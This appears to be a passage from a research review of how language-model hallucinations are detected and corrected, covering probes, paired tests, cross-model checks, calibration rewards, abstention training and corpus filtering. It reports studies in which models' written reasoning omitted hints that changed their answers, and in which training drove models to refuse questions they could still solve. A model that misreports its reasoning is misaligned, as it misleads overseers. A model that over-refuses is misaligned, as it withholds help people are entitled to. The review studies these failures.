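Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They took a model's wrong greedy answers and drew 15 more samples for each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer.

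They then compared nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors in four models, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The lower scores follow partly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since identical answers have an entropy of about zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so self-consistent errors can seem more reliable than correct answers. But other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking a model whether its own answer was true, and reading off the probability of "True", scored only 0.53–0.75.

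Written reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 samples from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with open-ended answers, reasoning reduced the number of different answers to 43–65% of the number without it. The probability a model gave to its answer could also point to a correct answer with reasoning off but to an error with reasoning on. Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, though these results don't mean that reasoning makes models less accurate overall.

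Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and decoding settings. If any version produced the right answer, the model evidently held the information in some usable form. If every version produced a confident wrong answer, they classed the error as persistent. Ten paraphrases gave almost the same classification as 30. (They call persistent errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that change by chance, so readers who compare the two papers need some care.)

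In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 36% of wrong responses were persistent errors when the instructions asked only for an answer. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut this to 4%, mostly because the models now expressed doubt. Detectors that rely on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors, up from about a third without the added instruction. Signals from inside the model detected persistent errors better than anything in the wording of the answers.

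### Probes

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers at each of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers run the model on many statements that they have labelled true or false, record the numbers at one layer, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. The most common rule is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

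The *h*s are the recorded numbers, and a score above zero means "true". Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* but does not change the model itself.

Probes can be very accurate on the kind of text they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 0.95 for Llama 3.3 70B in every domain tested. Probes trained on one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four. But neither these probes nor those from earlier research detected sycophantic lying unless the training data included it. Probes trained on all the domains together did well in every domain, so Llama's activity contains a usable general signal. In practice, though, researchers can't collect training examples of a bias that nobody has noticed.

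Probes can also learn the wrong lesson. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can succeed by detecting length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to detect whether the label fitted. Right and wrong answers carried both labels equally often, so length was no help. They trained the probes on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others as well. These are the AUROC scores for Gemma 2 2B:

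| What the probe learned to detect | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Whether the label fits the answer | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The two probes seem equally good until they are tested on new questions. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers also changed the point in the text at which they recorded the numbers. Across the three small models they tested, the label probes scored 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval. On PopQA, which contains questions about obscure subjects, they scored 0.57–0.68, and the low end of that range is barely better than chance.

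Earlier results were less encouraging. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the methods it assessed beat chance on unfamiliar data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation: the pattern of activity that separates true from false differs from one task to another. The newer results show that this failure can be avoided, but a probe that scores well on trivia still needs a separate test before anyone uses it on, say, medical answers.

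### Truth or familiarity

A probe might also detect whether a statement is familiar to the model rather than whether it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. When a false answer comes from a strong association in the training text, the model processes it much as it would a recalled fact. If hundreds of websites had copied the council's date, a model could produce 1932 in much the same way as it produces 1937 for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a probe might accept both. Repeated sampling also misses these errors.

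In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied how familiar and unfamiliar material affects the stability of a model's judgments. They showed 21 open models 100 statements about things that don't exist, then asked whether a real fact was true. Some statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

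The typical model withdrew its earlier, correct judgment on 51–53% of facts about cities after the invented names, compared with 17–27% after the fictional ones. The gap was similar for word definitions but less clear for medicine. Odd spelling is unlikely to explain the effect, because the invented names had the same mix of letter pairs as real or fictional ones. The withdrawn facts often involved ambiguous names, technical terms or rare words such as "ptomaine".

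The researchers also retrained probes with the made-up statements labelled as true, which changed how the probes classified fewer than 8% of facts in every subject. This doesn't show that the models' internal representation of truth is far steadier than their answers, because relabelling a probe's training data is a very different disturbance from filling a model's context with nonsense. The study links familiarity with stability but doesn't establish how much a probe's score depends on familiarity.

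A direct test of whether a probe detects truth or familiarity would vary the two separately, using familiar truths, popular misconceptions, obscure truths and obscure falsehoods. A probe that detects truth would accept obscure truths, such as "Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1934", and reject popular misconceptions, while one that detects familiarity would do the reverse.

### Paired tests

A paired test needs no access to the inside of a model. The tester asks the same question twice with one irrelevant feature changed and sees whether the answer moves. The audit of state media's influence changed the language of the question in this way, and the warmth experiment added personal remarks from the user. The effect is a difference in error rates:

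effect = error rate with the feature − error rate without it

Suppose a tester has 400 questions about when bridges opened. One version of each question is plain, and the other adds, "My grandfather grew up beside it." The remark has no bearing on the date. The model gives these results:

| | Right with the remark | Wrong with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 302 | 38 |
| Wrong without it | 10 | 50 |

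The model is wrong on 60 questions (15%) without the remark and on 88 (22%) with it, an increase of 7 percentage points. Only the 48 questions that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other contribute to this figure. If the remark made no difference, those 48 should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 38 to 10 would then happen by chance about once in 16,000 tests, assuming that the questions are independent.

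Sampling alone also changes some answers, so it helps to ask the plain version twice and count how many differ. The remark also makes the question longer, so a third version with an equally long but neutral addition, such as "I am writing this on the bus", would show whether length was responsible. Dies and colleagues used a similar control when they matched the spelling of their invented names.

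A paired test detects only biases that depend on the feature it varies, so it misses any constant bias behind the 50 questions that the model gets wrong both times. If the model answers 1932 whatever the user says about a grandfather, the measured effect on that question is zero, even though the error is still systematic.

Pairs of contradictory statements can prove an error without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs in which exactly one statement must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if the tester doesn't know which. But the test misses the error when a model accepts only the false statement, because its answers are consistent.

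### Reference answers and who writes them

A consistent error that sounds familiar and persists when the question is reworded can be detected only by comparing the model's answer with an outside record, such as an answer key, a database, or the document the model was supposed to summarise. The test can be no more reliable than that record. If the council list wrongly gives 1932 as an opening date, a tester who relies on it will mark 1932 as correct and penalise a model that gives the true year. Checking a second record helps only if it was not copied from the first.

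Some apparent errors come from the answer key or the grading method. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined a panel of four models from different families on 198 difficult science questions. The panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong on six of them, but two of those six answers were right and differed from the key only in form. One was "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". In a smaller audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question for which the key gives option B and every model chose D. The models may share a misconception or the key may be wrong, and it takes a specialist to tell which.

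Bhandari and colleagues found another problem with PopQA. Its questions often contain ambiguous names, and the models frequently replied with requests to clarify which person or thing the user meant. Software that searched the replies for the reference answer marked these requests as errors, so this kind of test penalizes a model for requesting clarification of an unclear question.

The people who compile the record, turn it into an answer key and write the grading rules all help decide what counts as correct. Increasingly, the grader is also a language model, as it was for Tan and colleagues. Who decides may matter little for an opening date, but it matters a great deal for the closure of Pellow Mill Bridge. The council logged the closure as "maintenance", so a tester who relied on that log would count every mention of cracks as a hallucination. Where informed people disagree, a tester can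 have each side mark the answers separately, then publish both scores. This doesn't settle who is right, but it avoids presenting one side's record as the truth.

### Asking another model

Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers often have one model check another. This can help because models don't always make the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They had a second model process the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activity. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised the scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same set. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a variant that uses fewer resources by measuring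 how improbable the answer is under the second model.

But a checker is useful only where it doesn't share the mistake. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often two models both accept the same false claim:

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

FA stands for false agreement. *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case, both would accept 5%, because the weaker model would accept every false claim that the better one accepts.

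A study of 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters found that, on average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims. Among the claims that two models agreed were true, up to 37% were false, depending on the pair and the subject. Contradictory pairs of statements were enough to prove, without an answer key, that at least 11% of the agreed claims were false.

Users are often advised to choose a checker from a different developer. With one type of probe, this lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is consistent with the formula, because a more independent checker that makes more mistakes can leave the rate of false agreement unchanged. A checker's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who developed it. Adding more checkers also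 has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

These figures look much worse than the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Tan and colleagues' models wrote their own answers, which can be wrong in many ways. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged ready-made claims, and the only way to be wrong about a false claim is to accept it. A model that checks another's work also judges ready-made claims, so it may approve 1932 even if it would never have given that answer itself.

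The overlap also varies by subject. Excluding the two grading mistakes, the panel in *LLMs as a Jury* was unanimously wrong on 2% of the science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one chemistry question, all four models reached the same wrong number because they made the same modelling assumption, whereas careless slips would have produced different numbers.

### Asking the model for its reasons

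A user who doubts an answer can also ask the model to explain it, but the explanation is also generated text and may not mention what changed the answer. Suppose a model gives 1934 as the date of a bridge, then changes its answer to 1932 when a user suggests that year, adding that the county built many bridges under its road programme in 1932. If the answer returns to 1934 when the suggestion is removed, the suggestion changed the answer, rather than the road programme.

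In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning would mention them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Both are early reasoning models, but newer models also leave out relevant facts. In 2026 tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of short justifications mentioned that a document contradicted what the model had learned.

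Explanations are still worth reading, although they are more useful for finding wrong answers than for confirming right ones. A tester has good reason to distrust an answer if the explanation shows that the model followed the user's date, but hardly any reason to trust it just because the explanation doesn't mention the user. The tester can also check a stated reason with a paired test. If the model gives the road programme as its reason, the tester can add that the programme began in 1935 and ask again. If the answer stays at 1932, it probably never depended on the programme.

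### Auditing by cause

The methods so far establish that a model errs, and sometimes in which direction. They say less about where the error came from, which is what a regulator or developer would need to know. In a 2026 Comment in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, Vidotto observes that fluent answers on disputed subjects can leave users feeling that someone is deliberately misleading them. He thinks the search for an intention is mostly a distraction. The causes he names are structural, such as training that favours plausible text, incentives to be persuasive, and unequal access to publishing and digitisation. He proposes a form of "epistemic auditing" that distinguishes four kinds of distortion. The table pairs each with a test that an auditor could run on answers about Pellow Mill Bridge:

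| Distortion | Comparison | At Pellow Mill Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Answers against independent records | Does the opening programme confirm 1932? |
| Systematic omission | Many answers against a list of relevant facts | How often do answers about the closure mention cracks? |
| Corpus bias | Answers against the make-up of the training text | How many pages about the closure copy the press release? |
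| Distortion from post-training or the prompt | The same questions before and after post-training, or with and without the operator's instructions | Do the cracks disappear only after the change? |

The categories overlap because two describe what is wrong with an answer and the other two describe what caused the error. For example, leaving out the cracks is an omission, and its cause could be 80 copied press releases, raters who liked short answers, or an operator's instruction to avoid alarming residents. An auditor would therefore classify most faults twice. The scheme also has no obvious place for errors from retrieved pages. These could count as part of the prompt, but a bad search result needs a quite different remedy from a bad instruction.

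Distinguishing the causes of systematic errors would help to assign responsibility. The developer chooses the corpus and the post-training, while a company that builds a product on the model may have written its instructions. Outsiders can check for factual errors and omissions with only a chatbot and a good library. To test why these occur, outsiders need the training text, the model as it was before post-training, and the operator's instructions. Most of this is public for a fully documented family such as Olmo 3. For most commercial chatbots, an outside auditor can show that information is missing but can only guess who or what caused the omission.

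## How systematic errors are corrected

Once an audit has traced an error to a stage in a language model's production, developers can try to change that stage. The prompt is the easiest thing to change, but when Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked models to avoid inaccuracies, most overgeneralised more. Other remedies change how tests score a model, the behaviour rewarded in training, the texts it learns from, the sources it searches, or the record that accompanies its claims.

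### Stating the price of an error

Under ordinary scoring, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so a model gets a better score on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose changing this with open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The bridge question might then read: "What year did Pellow Mill Bridge open? A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and 'I don't know' earns 0."

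A penalty of *L* points makes answering worthwhile only if the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering beats abstaining on average only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A tester can create the same incentive without penalties by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75, the 60% answer averages 0.60, while abstaining scores 0.75. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this scheme into the first one. Kalai and colleagues used the version with credit for abstaining in their trial because it is easier to explain.

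In February 2026 they put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first with no rubric and then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. In this remedy the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains. (Where the rubric set no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.) Each cell shows the average score without the check and then with it:

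| Model | No rubric, no penalty | No rubric, penalty of 1 | Rubric, no penalty | Rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

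The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, and subtracting the second column from it gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions but also lowered accuracy by seven points, so a developer who adopted it would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard. When the rubric was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

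Stating the penalty in the question also helped on its own, without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

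The check needs three calls to the model instead of one, and it can't catch an error that the model repeats, such as answering 1932 both times. Open rubrics have limits too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so tests without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. Their scheme also doesn't account for hedged replies such as "probably 1934".

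### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also build a penalty into training. One method has the model state its confidence with each answer and penalises the squared gap between that figure and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This penalty is called the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *c*, the average penalty is

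*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The stated confidence *c* doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when *c* equals *p*. When the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.40 for stating 100%.

With the penalty alone, a model could give a wrong answer, such as that Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1066, state a confidence of 0%, and receive no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds one point for a right answer. When the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right, *p*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating *p* as its confidence.

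A logarithmic penalty also favours honesty, because its minimum is at the true probability, but it would not work here. An honest answer with 60% confidence would receive an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the zero that the absurd answer with 0% confidence would still receive.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They compared it with the same model trained only to be right:

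| | Rewarded for right answers only | Rewarded for confidence too |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six unfamiliar sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar material and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar material, confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. This analysis also makes replies longer. The model trained with the confidence reward used an average of 249 tokens with the analysis and 113 without it, and its calibration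 error without it was only 0.09.

Accuracy can fall further. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained models on mathematics with this reward and tested them on similar problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8%, compared with 56.9% under the ordinary reward, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. The paper's own method has the model state a second figure, its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, giving 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama, and calibrated both models slightly better.

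Reporting confidence accurately does not correct a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence with each answer. The confidence figure helps only if a user reads it or software withholds answers below some threshold.

### Training models to abstain

The more direct approach is to reward abstention during training, with one point for a right answer, a deduction for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". Several attempts produced models that refused far too often. With a penalty of 3, a model that would get 40% of its training questions right averages −1.4 points per question if it answers everything and zero if it refuses everything. Ideally it would learn to answer only the questions it is likely to get right, but the same parameters affect its behaviour on many questions, so a change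 that makes refusal more likely on hard questions can spread to easy ones. As the model answers less often, training has few right answers to reward.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model fades along with the reward gradient, so it can't stop the model from moving towards abstaining on every question. The average reward meanwhile rises towards zero, which makes the training curve look like progress. In the paper's experiments, two models stopped answering questions they could demonstrably still solve after only ten training steps, although the larger one later recovered. *KARL* (2026) also reports that fixed rewards often drive models to abstain on every question.

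Other attempts produced models that abstained at the same rate whatever penalty the user stated. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to a step in a popular training method. The method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Take a group of two right and two wrong answers:

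| Penalty | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Rewards after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 9 | 1, 1, −9, −9 | −4 | 5 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

The last column is identical, so the model gets no information about the size of the penalty for an error. He and colleagues drop the division. The penalty then becomes enormous for users who want near-certainty, so they also scale down the rewards at high targets, phasing in this scaling during training.

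Their trained model accepts a target accuracy in the prompt, such as 0.9 for answers that should be right 90% of the time. When the target was raised from 0.1 to 0.9 across eight tests, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Average accuracy still fell short of the higher targets.

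The results also vary widely by subject, and the training worked worst on the obscure facts that models are most prone to guess. On school mathematics, accuracy never fell below the target. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the model could answer only 5%, and accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 38 points. A model with 30 billion parameters did little better, falling short by 37 points.

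A developer can instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). They trained a selector on 8,000 question-answer pairs to estimate whether an answer was right, and released only answers that scored above a threshold. On trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the model's estimate that its answer was true. Of the released answers, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. Of all questions, the share answered wrongly was about 4.5% with either method, while the share answered correctly was about 26% with the selector and 16% with the filter.

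On a second collection, NQ-Open, the same selector scored worse than refusing every question. Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain and found no consistent gain, but they used only 504 questions, so a large developer might do better. A separate threshold would still have an advantage, because an operator can raise it for a hospital and lower it for a quiz without retraining the model. Che and colleagues similarly recommend rewarding honest confidence during training and having the operator apply the threshold afterwards.

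### Filtering the corpus

All these rewards depend on an answer key. If the key copies the council list, training will reward a confident "1932" and penalise the true year. The rewards also do little to correct a claim that the model learned from thousands of slanted pages if no key covers it. For such cases, developers can change the text the model learns from.

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They began with blacklists of websites, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council. The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics by the words they contained, then removed the topics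 whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Blocking websites is precise but misses copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the state-coordinated text in their Chinese corpus. Removing whole topics catches many of these copies, but it removes pages regardless of their accuracy. The lost pages could include a careful Russian history of a famine, an exiled journalist's report from the front and an advice page for gay teenagers.

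The closure of Pellow Mill Bridge, with its 80 copied press releases and 20 eyewitness pages, shows how much the choice of filter matters:

| Filter | Pages left | Share that blame cracks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% |
| Block the council's own website | 100 | 20% |
| Remove every page about the closure | 0 | – |
| Keep one copy of the press release | 21 | 95% |

The first filter has no effect because the copies are on other sites. The topic filter removes both the press release and the witness accounts, so a model asked about the closure would have to guess or decline to answer. Keeping one copy works best here, but it requires software that can recognise a press release after a website has reworded it.

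Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the model on five benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam knowledge. None of these measures whether the filter made answers about topics such as the war in Ukraine more accurate. To test this, a developer could train one small model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, ask both the same questions in Russian and Ukrainian, and count omissions as well as false statements. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama found clear differences after adding only a few thousand articles, which suggests that such a test is practical.

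In this case, a regulator and the developer's staff decided what to exclude from the model's training data. The regulator has public authority only in Latvia, where it restricts websites to protect local audiences. Choosing training text for Russian speakers everywhere is a different task. The staff knew their data but had to judge whole topics from keywords. A critic could object that a government could use the same procedure to remove criticism of itself. The developers can reasonably reply that leaving everything in is also a choice, and that it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most copies.

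No choice of text is neutral, so it matters whether outsiders can examine it. Bergmanis and colleagues disclosed their topics and the share of documents removed, more than the public knows about most commercial corpora. A fuller account would include a random sample of the removed pages, checked for accuracy by Russian speakers who disagree about politics. If a third of the sample were accurate history, the developers could narrow the filter.

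Developers can also give neglected text more weight in training. The TildeOpen team repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times and gave languages equal shares at the start and end of training. Human reviewers found up to ten times fewer linguistic errors in the model's output than in the output of leading competing models. On tests of knowledge, it scored about the same as other models of its size. Repeating text teaches a model to write better Latvian, but it can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down, such as the location of the old ford at Pellow Mill.

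### Choosing the sources

An assistant that searches for documents can use a selected library instead of the open web. OpenScholar, a system for reviewing scientific literature, searches 45 million open-access papers. Ai2, the research institute that built it with the University of Washington, explains in its announcement *Now in Nature* (2026) that the system searches the full text of the papers, adds relevant passages to its context and cites them for its claims. It then assesses and refines its own draft.

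The research on OpenScholar appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to the journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts. OpenScholar's gain in correctness was much smaller, at 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, another tool for reviewing literature. Getting a model to cite real papers is evidently easier than getting it to draw the right conclusions from them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of OpenScholar's advantage over current assistants that search.

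The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026) reports that sixteen scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with ones written by experts and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time. This preference is weak evidence of accuracy. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes the OpenScholar paper as attributing the advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 words in one comparison and 1,447 in the other, while the experts' averaged 424. Experts might have covered as much if they had been allowed three times the space.

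A library of papers keeps out most blog posts but can still include bad sources. A system that relies on journals could have picked up bixonimania from the *Cureus* article before its retraction. Restricting the library to open-access papers also leaves out paywalled research, which would skew answers in any field where paywalled papers report different results. But because the model, index and data are public, outsiders can investigate which passages led to a given sentence. The researchers say such systems can't fully automate literature reviews.

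### Keeping a record of claims and reasons

Some proposals would go further and attach a structured record to each claim. A record for the bridge might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pellow Mill Bridge opened in 1932 |
| Basis | Council list |
| Evidence against | Parish history gives 1934 |
| Status | Disputed |
| History | First recorded as settled; changed after the parish history was found |

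In *The Epistemic Suite*, Matthew Kelly (2025), a different Kelly from the philosopher of bias, summarises a 2025 design by Craig Steven Wright. Wright's system would hold explicit beliefs, justify its answers from them, detect contradictions, and log every accepted or rejected claim in a form that nobody could secretly alter. An auditor could use this log to answer many questions. The system could decline to answer when it could not verify a claim, and the log would show why.

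Kelly's own proposal works on existing models from the outside. Before anyone judges whether an answer is true, investigators examine how it was produced, including the prompt, the training data and the system's settings. They record contradictions, missing sources and unwarranted certainty as notes for people to weigh, without giving a verdict.

Both remain proposals. Kelly describes Wright's design as a vision of future systems, and his own paper sets out principles and procedures but reports no experiment, so there are no error rates to weigh against the extra work. A secure log proves that nobody has changed an entry, but the entry may have been false from the start. If a language model fills in the "basis" field, it may name a source that had no effect on the answer, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning usually omitted the hint that had changed its answer. Kelly relies partly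 on the model to carry out his procedures, though he warns that a model's claim to have run a check is not evidence that it did. He also expects that official-looking explanations and lists of sources can make a weak answer more persuasive.

A fair trial would plant errors in some answers, give people the same answers with and without records, and measure how many errors they found and how long it took. Some of the records should also be wrong, because those could do the most harm.

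### Where the remedies conflict

A model that answers only above a confidence threshold makes fewer errors but leaves more questions unanswered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstention directly controls the balance between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. A cautious model will abstain most on subjects with little text, so people who ask about a small language or a poorly documented community will get the fewest answers. Abstaining serves them better than inventing answers, but it doesn't fill the gaps left by the training corpus.

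Similar trade-offs arise within a single answer. A model asked about the bridge can give only the decade, which is fairly safe, or add the year, the engineer and the cost, any of which could be wrong. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user state how factual an answer must be and trained models on synthetic examples of such requests. The models became better at meeting the requirement and also kept more information in their answers, so some of the apparent conflict between accuracy and detail came from poor training.

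Checking answers for consistency, which is meant to reduce guessing, can also reduce their variety. Suppose that when asked why the council built the bridge, a model cites the road to market 90% of the time and work for the unemployed 10% of the time. Both reasons are true, but a careless check that compares two answers might treat them as inconsistent and make the model abstain whenever they differ, which would happen 18% of the time. Unemployment's share of the remaining answers would fall from 10% to 1.2%, because the check squares the probabilities just as a temperature of 0.5 does. A check that made the model abstain only when both answers could not be true together would avoid this.

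Raising the temperature makes output more varied but less reliable, as Mohsin and colleagues observe. At a temperature of 2, unemployment's share of the explanations would rise from 10% to 25%. But with "19" already in place, the chance of completing the bridge's opening year correctly would fall from 18% to about 6%, assuming that the 96 unlisted endings are equally likely, because most of the added variety would be wrong years. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) cites work that recommends matching variety to the task, with little for factual questions and more for storytelling. The two questions about the bridge suggest that variety should also depend on how many true answers a question has, since both are factual but only one has several.

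Temperature is also a crude way to recover rare answers. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) found that raising it often fails to make a model cover more of the range of answers it should. A model has to learn that range in training before any setting can bring it out, and changing the training objective gave a better balance of quality and coverage. Using several different models can also preserve variety, but each added model brings its own errors. A user who wants to know why the council built the bridge can avoid much of the conflict between quality and coverage by asking for all the documented reasons, with a source for each, because one answer can then be both complete and checkable.
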